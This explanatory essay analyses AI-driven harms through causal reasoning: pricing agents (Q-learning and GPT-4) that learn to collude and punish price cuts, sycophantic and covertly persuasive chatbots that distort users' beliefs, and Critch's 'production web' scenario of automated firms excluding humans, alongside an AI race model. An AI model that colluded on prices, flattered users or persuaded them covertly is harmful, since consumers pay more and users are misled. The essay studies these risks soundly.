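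Matching A's low price is also in B's own interest, since it earns B $60 and ignoring it earns $30. But two learning programs won't necessarily end up here. If both always charged the low price, neither could gain by changing, so that outcome would be stable too. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out what they learn.

### Simulated sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and nearly all of the sessions continued until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. Average final profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive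 level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly trained program may have missed a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for one period and then let both continue. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense as a punishment but not as a drift back to a resting point.

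The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and they priced close to the competitive level. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Adding sellers reduced the gain less, from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

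The most common objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to learn, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Training them beforehand only partly solves this, because each pair learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Critics add that a competitor could exploit such a program, and that real sellers would not all use the same method in the same simple market.

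Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before learning was complete, and that the new pairs stabilized in less than a tenth of the original time, though with somewhat lower profits. Both replies concern a simulation. A real market and a different kind of AI test the objection better.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report each price change to the authorities in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but stations did not disclose whether they used it, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station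 as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test.

Stations that adopted pricing algorithms might have had higher margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To account for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of encouragement from headquarters, which should make a station more likely to adopt but be unrelated to the quality of its manager.

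| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, although they should have if the software had worked by predicting demand better. Where two stations competed, margins rose only about a year after both had adopted the software, which fits a period of learning. These stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

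The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. For markets where both stations adopted, Assad's first working paper estimated that margins rose 28%, compared with 38% in the 2021 version. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put the increase at almost 40% in their summary of the final study. That study used four measures, identified about 20% of stations as adopters and included markets with three stations. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), confirms that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

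The researchers inferred adoption because they could not see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. Some of the increase may therefore come from a shared vendor rather than from separate programs that learned to respond to each other.

### Sellers that use language models

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in much the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal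 that the competitor was a computer program.

The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, and also when the two agents had different instructions. The first set produced higher prices and close to monopoly profits, while the second produced an average price of about 1.69.

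To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Because the researchers changed the notes directly, this is better evidence that the notes affected prices than the fact that agents with high prices often wrote about price wars.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the higher prices. The average price was 1.79. Profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so the newer model still colluded, though less successfully than GPT-4 had.

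The critics' point about special settings has more force here. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one focused on short-term profit | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
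| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers therefore tend to weaken collusion, except for differences in model size, where the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The effect of the number of sellers is less settled. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level in all three experiments, although they chose how much to produce and invest instead of setting prices directly. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which also studied firms that chose quantities, found that language-model agents divided a multi-product market among themselves.

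The wording of the agents' instructions also affects prices in ways that are hard to predict. Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices from two agents whose instructions set a short time horizon. But when Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely moved. A seller could not safely rely on such an instruction to prevent collusion.

Together, these studies counter the claim that algorithmic collusion requires years of training, but they do not show how common it is. The experiments used simple markets with few sellers, and the only field study among them covers a product that is nearly the same everywhere and whose prices every competitor can see.

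### The exchange unrolled over time

A's price affects B's price, which affects A's. Dated variables remove this loop, as they did for the two rival companies:

prices of A and B on day 1 → prices of A and B on day 2 → prices of A and B on day 3

Each price has an arrow to both of the next day's prices. No arrows connect prices on the same day because the sellers choose at the same time. Two more variables represent whether each seller has adopted the software, and each has an arrow to all of that seller's later prices. The result is a directed acyclic graph, and the price cut in the two-seller example is an intervention on one of its variables.

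The effects of adoption in the German markets with two stations fit a simple equation. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two stations' decisions, 1 if a station adopts and 0 if it does not:

increase in margin = 3.2 cents × A₁ × A₂

The harm needs both causes, as with the fire in the wet forest, so if both stations have adopted pricing algorithms, each adoption passes the but-for test. Either station could have prevented the harm by not adopting, contrary to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume about structural risks. But neither has a reason to hold back, since both earn more when both adopt. An analyst who studied each adoption on its own would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the two together have none either.

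The same problem affects safety tests. A regulator who tested A's program against a seller with fixed prices would see it compete normally. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs in simulated scenarios before sellers use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. These tests could catch some such programs, but a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does. Whether the response keeps prices high depends on what the other program has learned from it, and the experiment with new partners shows how much this varies between pairs.

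*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that groups of AI agents can drift into collusion even when each agent is well aligned, and that audits of single agents will miss it. The paper calls its approach theoretical and cites other researchers' market experiments as support. The pricing studies are evidence that such drift can happen in markets, but not that groups of agents lose other kinds of good behaviour in the same way.

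The unrolled graph also suggests remedies. High prices depend on the arrows from one seller's price to the other's next price, and the programs without memory priced competitively because they lacked these arrows. Delaying when sellers see each other's prices weakens the arrows. In the two-seller example, A gains $30 from a price cut and later loses $40. If the loss comes the next day, it is equivalent to losing $36 today, which is more than the gain. If sellers saw each other's prices late enough for the loss to come three days after the cut, it would be equivalent to losing only about $29 today, and the cut would be profitable. In Germany, however, the real-time reports that let stations monitor each other also help drivers find cheap fuel. Delaying the data for everyone could protect competition between programs but make it harder for customers to shop around.

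Estimating the arrows requires detailed data. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, estimated them for simulated markets with agents based on nine language models. They tested whether one seller's prices over the previous five rounds helped predict the other's next price. This test identifies a cause only if no hidden factor affects both prices. In their simulation, costs were fixed, demand had no random shocks, and the software recorded everything the agents saw. Real fuel stations face the same changes in oil prices, which could make their prices move together even if no station reacted to another.

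The records must also be frequent enough. If stations react within minutes but an analyst has only daily averages, each station's price will seem to affect the other's on the same day, so the graph will again contain a loop. Because the programs keep learning, the rule that turns yesterday's prices into today's may also change. The graph then needs a variable for what each program has learned, and outsiders cannot normally observe this.

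Even perfect price records may not be enough to reveal collusion sustained by the threat of punishment, because if no company cuts its prices, the records contain no punishments. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut because they controlled the simulation. They suggest that courts and competition authorities demand the pricing programs from companies they suspect and test them in a replica of the market.

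### Laws against agreements

Competition law mostly targets agreements between sellers, and there is no agreement when two programs only react to each other's public prices. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. The law handles cases in which competitors share a vendor or private data better. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information.

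In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to follow the algorithm's recommended prices. Neither ban covers two sellers who independently adopt different programs.

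A ban on all pricing software would be simpler to enforce but would lose the software's benefits. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that rents set with algorithms respond faster to market conditions and can fall further in a downturn. Assad and colleagues found that stations with no local competitor lowered their highest prices after adopting the software.

Regulators could instead hold sellers responsible for understanding their software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Small merchants may find it hard to act on that warning. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not, although agents based on GPT-4 had done so in their experiments.

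## Repeated use of AI assistants and whether small effects add up

A person who talks to an AI assistant every day is in a feedback loop with it, much as two rival pricing programs are with each other. The assistant's answer can affect what the person believes and asks next, and the next answer depends on that question. Even if every answer is acceptable by itself, the person could end up lonelier, more dependent or worse at their job after a year.

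Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) that safety assessments tend to overlook harm that builds up over repeated use. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would pass them all. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation and learns which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

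### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues call this oversight "trajectory neglect". A trajectory is the whole history of use, including its order and timing and any changes in the system or the person. They give three reasons why harm that builds up is hard to see:

- **Salience.** No single moment attracts attention. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record.
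- **Attribution.** People bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to a conversation. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the isolation may have led the person to the assistant.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, whereas a test of single answers usually has a clear target.

Much of the argument rests on social media, where every post in a feed can be permissible while the feed as a whole stays narrow. Li and colleagues hypothesize that AI assistants could strengthen this effect because they write each reply for the individual, infer what the person means, may remember earlier sessions, and give advice on many parts of life.

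Li and colleagues also caution that repetition is not itself a harm. Repetition helps people learn, and advice is supposed to change what people do. An assessor therefore has to name a specific bad outcome and examine how it relates to use of the assistant. This makes the argument testable, but they offer no data of their own on how much harm occurs or how often assessors miss it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

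Political opinion is a good place to look for small effects adding up, because researchers can measure it easily. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

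Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which equals 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation because it came last, leaving less time for opinions to drift back. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at that rate, about 8 or 9 would be left after a month, still far more than 1.

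Fading also limits how far small effects can build up. Suppose each week of covert persuasion shifts opinion by d points, and 80% of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next, which leaves 41% after four weeks. The total then approaches a ceiling:

d + 0.8d + 0.64d + … = 5d

Small effects add up to a large one only if they last. With fading, the total after eight weeks is 4.2d. If that equals 1 point, years of the same treatment would raise it only to about 1.2 points. If nothing faded, a total of 1 point at eight weeks would grow to 6.5 points after a year.

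The result gives less reason to fear covert political persuasion by chatbots, at least on a topic that comes up only occasionally. It is less relevant to Li and colleagues' example, in which the assistant agrees with the user, because people may resist a chatbot that argues against their views but welcome one that confirms them.

In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, AI systems shifted people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of such effects outside studies. Velez and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The lack of visible effects is by itself weak evidence that there are none, since nobody could distinguish a 1-point shift from everything else that influences an election.

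### Warning signs in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used a language model to rate each conversation for the danger that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions. It did not address whether people are losing influence over institutions.

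Of the three kinds of severe risk, the risk of false beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Most often the assistant enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed, and it rarely invented anything. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

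The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message the AI had drafted, then regretted it and told the AI "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The rates could also be too high. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, but that is weak evidence about false alarms when the events are so rare. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from false alarms alone.

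Within single conversations there is some evidence of accumulation. In most of the groups of conversations with distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation. But Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and the same overall rate could mean very different things. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year:

- If all users face the same risk of 0.076% each time, about 32% of them will have at least one severe conversation in a year, and few will have more than two.
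- If the whole risk falls on 1% of users, each of those users will have about 38 severe conversations a year and everyone else will have none.

The second situation is much closer to what Li and colleagues fear. Only data that link a person's conversations could distinguish the two.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started submitting ratings.

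### Loneliness as a cause and an effect of use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, and 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, and 404 Media reported that those who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained use of AI companions predicts less contact with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being.

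Heavy chatbot use can be linked to loneliness even if chatbots have no effect on it. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 2,000 are lonely, and 60% of lonely people use chatbots heavily but only 20% of the others do. Then 600 of the 800 heavy users (75%) are lonely, compared with 400 of the other 1,200 people (33%).

The causal graph has an arrow from use to loneliness and another from loneliness to use. Dated variables remove this loop, as they did for rival sellers' prices, because use this month affects loneliness next month, and loneliness this month affects use next month. Repeated surveys like Folk and Dunn's help researchers estimate these effects by showing whether heavier use comes before or after an increase in loneliness. They don't rule out a third factor, such as a divorce that first increases chatbot use and later increases loneliness. If chatbots affect people's mood within days,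 researchers also can't determine the order of events from surveys taken every three months.

Random assignment solves both problems. If a coin toss decides who gets a chatbot, loneliness no longer affects who uses one, and about half of each group in the town will be lonely at the start. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the chatbot.

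A randomised trial can show the effects only of what it randomises. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, comparing text with two types of voice, and personal conversations with other kinds. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. Li and colleagues note that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the study did not randomise the amount of use, so this finding, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused those outcomes.

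### Trials of prolonged use

Researchers who randomised access itself have found little effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either chat with the AI companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming. But the trial was small, and a simple comparison of two groups of this size would miss an effect of 0.25 standard deviations about 60% of the time.

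Chatbots do not seem to cure loneliness either. In a trial with new college students, also reported by 404 Media, texting with a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not.

Kirk and colleagues designed a trial that could detect more directly whether effects add up. They altered a language model internally to make it friendlier or more distant, and 2,028 people talked to one version of it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once. On a 100-point scale, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

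Some signs of attachment still grew. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that the trial was ending and participants were about to lose access.

The results for conversation topic are better evidence that small effects add up. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics with an AI, and those who discussed personal matters relied on it more. The difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' mental or social health.

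The researchers also gave some participants a version that could remember earlier conversations. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, which counts somewhat against Li and colleagues' suggestion that memory strengthens the loop.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of harm in Li and colleagues' example. A sycophantic AI readily agrees with users and affirms their views. In a trial with 1,364 people, three groups held 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model, and a fourth group used no AI.

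Participants who used the sycophantic version of the AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the AI made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and that this narrower gap between the AI and other people statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

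This trial is the best evidence that individually acceptable answers can do some harm, but weaker evidence that the harm accumulates. The sycophantic version made people more inclined to seek advice from AI, but this shift appeared early and then persisted. Of the ratings participants gave after each conversation, only feeling understood rose over time, and Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend. The group without AI did not complete the weekly surveys, so the trial cannot show whether using a neutral AI also affects social satisfaction.

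Training might create a slower feedback loop, since developers often train new models on users' ratings. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models behaved in a friendlier and more relationship-seeking way, with scores rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

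The link between these facts is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues had a scoring model of the kind developers use in training choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited a harmful answer. This did not change the share of harmful replies much.

### Doctors' skills after AI arrives

Some fear that people who rely on AI at work will lose the skills they need when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing how often doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

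A fall of 6 points would matter to patients, but the review points out that the season, longer-term trends or a change in the type of patient could also explain it. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The sample of doctors was also small, with 19 carrying out all 1,443 procedures.

The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in this way. The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence as scarce. It tracked how often doctors with different levels of experience found polyps of at least 5 millimetres, as a substitute for the adenoma rate.

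Introducing AI at different hospitals at different times would help separate its effect from other changes. Suppose two hospitals each have a detection rate of 28% without AI, and a coin toss decides that the first will introduce AI in April and the second in July. By June, the detection rate in procedures done without AI has fallen to 22% at the first hospital and 25% at the second. Changes that affected both hospitals explain 3 points of the first hospital's 6-point fall, which leaves 3 for AI. If the second hospital's rate then falls further after July, the evidence that AI contributed to the decline is stronger. A real trial would need many hospitals, and researchers should choose at random which procedures are done without AI, so that doctors cannot reserve AI for particular patients.

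### Small averages

Even a well-designed trial can give a misleading impression if readers look only at the average. Suppose a chatbot makes 5% of its users 19 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and everyone else 1 point less lonely. The average change is:

0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 1 = 0

A trial could find no average effect even if one user in 20 was badly harmed. Researchers can look for such a group, but if they test 20 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Choosing a few groups in advance reduces this risk. Ibrahim and colleagues did this and found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Their trial could still have missed a small group they had not considered, or people who dropped out because they were struggling.

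A small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If loneliness among a billion users followed a bell curve, and severe loneliness meant being at least two standard deviations above the average, about 23 million users would be severely lonely. If chatbots then made everyone lonelier by 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the covert persuasion effect, that number would rise by 1.9 million. A simple trial would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

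The total also depends on whether the effects are in the same direction. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against what each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out. An assistant that pushed a billion people in the same direction by 1 percentage point would change 10 million minds.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The trials support the modest claim that people who discuss personal matters with an AI come to rely on it more, and that the difference grows over a few weeks. They also show that sycophantic answers can leave people less satisfied with human company, though longer use may not make this worse. The evidence contradicts the idea that occasional covert arguments soon add up to a large change in political opinion, and it does not support the idea that a few weeks of chatbot use make the average person lonelier.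 The loss of medical skill is plausible but poorly tested.

Li and colleagues worry most about the effects of years of use and about harms that reinforce one another, but nobody has yet tested their claims about either. Eight weeks is long for an experiment in this field but much shorter than the years of use that concern them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's broader hypothesis that many smaller disruptions from AI could accumulate into a catastrophe is also untested.

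A modeller can already draw the causal graph, and the sycophancy trial points to one useful intervention, which is to change how the AI responds. Offering users a choice of styles would probably do less, since most users in the trial chose the sycophantic one. The modeller still needs to know how quickly the effects fade and how unevenly they are spread across users. AI developers are well placed to estimate both, because they could introduce a feature such as memory to randomly chosen users at different times and compare the groups for a year or more. They would have to track sensitive conversations throughout, and Li and colleagues warn that such safety research must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

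## Competition among AI developers

An AI developer that made its assistant less flattering could lose users to a rival, since most people in the sycophancy trial preferred the flattering version. Developers face similar choices when they decide how long to test a new system, or whether to stop training one that has misbehaved. Many writers on AI risk therefore treat competitive pressure as a cause of harm. In the ten-firm case, this pressure was a single number that a regulator could lower. Among real developers, the pressure on each comes from what the others do, so it is less clear what to measure or change.

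### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines humans gradually losing control of the economy through competition. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that can operate without anything from outside it.

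These companies sell abundant, cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims do not include human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with different actors taking the steps, but with the same ending each time. In the second version, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs or fall behind. In the fourth, self-running online organisations do most of the work, and events that took years in the other versions take months.

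Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. Different people take the lead along the way, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. Critch thinks such a process needs a control loop to keep it on course. In the production web, the loop is competition, which rewards fast producers and eliminates slow ones.

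Critch offers two explanations of the same catastrophe. In the first, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being mainly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce created processes that gradually excluded people. One remedy, based on the first explanation, is to give every agent strong preferences against harming humanity. The other, based on the second, is to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both remedies valuable and probably necessary. They are also compatible in a causal graph, where the pressure is upstream of the agents' decisions and an intervention at either point could prevent the harm.

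However, the stories are weak evidence for the second explanation. Each new version changes who takes a step, but none reduces the competition, so they do not show that less competition would lead to a better ending. Critch also wrote all the endings, so their agreement illustrates what a robust process would look like but cannot show that the real economy contains one.

### Companies that serve their shareholders

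In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their owners intend), objected that competition explains why companies produce and invest as much as they can, but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as quickly and take part in the same trade. It would then spend its wealth on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes food and air. If the shareholders die instead, that is an ordinary alignment failure, and the natural remedy is better alignment.

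Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's board of directors at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to proceed without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board does this while wishing the others would stop. The AIs follow their instructions throughout, and the boards fail because they can't reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want.

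This dispute is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about how much a company would lose by remaining under human control. Christiano thinks the loss would be very small. He imagines an owner who reinvests 95% of income while others reinvest 99%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, this owner will have grown 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, and will have 69% of the original share of the economy. But if human oversight cut a company's growth rate by 20%, the company would keep only 16% of its share by that point. Critch's story is much more plausible if oversight slows growth a lot.

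Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a few large powers control most of the world economy and would have the motive and the means to force a slowdown if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of extinction. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power. Both figures were personal judgements, and he gave no calculation for them.

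### A race in which caution costs speed

Shulman had already helped build a mathematical model of such a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suppose that n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

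A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters more than skimping on safety.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. The gain and the cost balance when:

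ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. At this point no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity lead to less safety. With μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
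|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because it helps teams see when cutting corners would give them an advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. This is a drawback of policies encouraging developers to publish what their systems can do, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to make agreements.

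Adding teams also usually raises the chance of disaster, but not always. With μ = 5, an enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues look only for equilibria, but their assumptions also imply that one team's restraint can lead the other to take fewer risks. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 and no information. Both choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose one team binds itself to complete safety. If the other stays at 0.5, it wins seven races out of eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%. But the other team can now win without taking such large risks. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to 12%.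 The cautious team also gains, since its chance of winning with a safe AI rises from 25% to 33%.

One team's restraint can therefore lead a rival to show restraint too, but only if the first team's promise to be cautious is binding. Otherwise, once the rival holds back, the first team would do better still by cutting its own safety. The result also depends on a single race with one winner, and on each team fearing a disaster it causes itself.

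### When one developer slows down

Commercial developers sell their systems side by side for years, and any of them could cause an accident. Suppose that developers A and B each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a certain period, independently of each other. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

A now slows down to test its systems more thoroughly, which cuts its chance to 2%. The effect on the total depends on B. Suppose both developers started with the same number of customers, and B's chance grows in proportion to its number of customers because it has more money for development and less time to check each system.

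| Response to A's slowdown | A's chance | B's chance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because A does not slow down | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| B carries on as before | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Half of A's customers move to B | 2% | 15% | 16.7% |
| All of A's customers move to B | 2% | 20% | 21.6% |
| B slows down as well | 2% | 2% | 4% |

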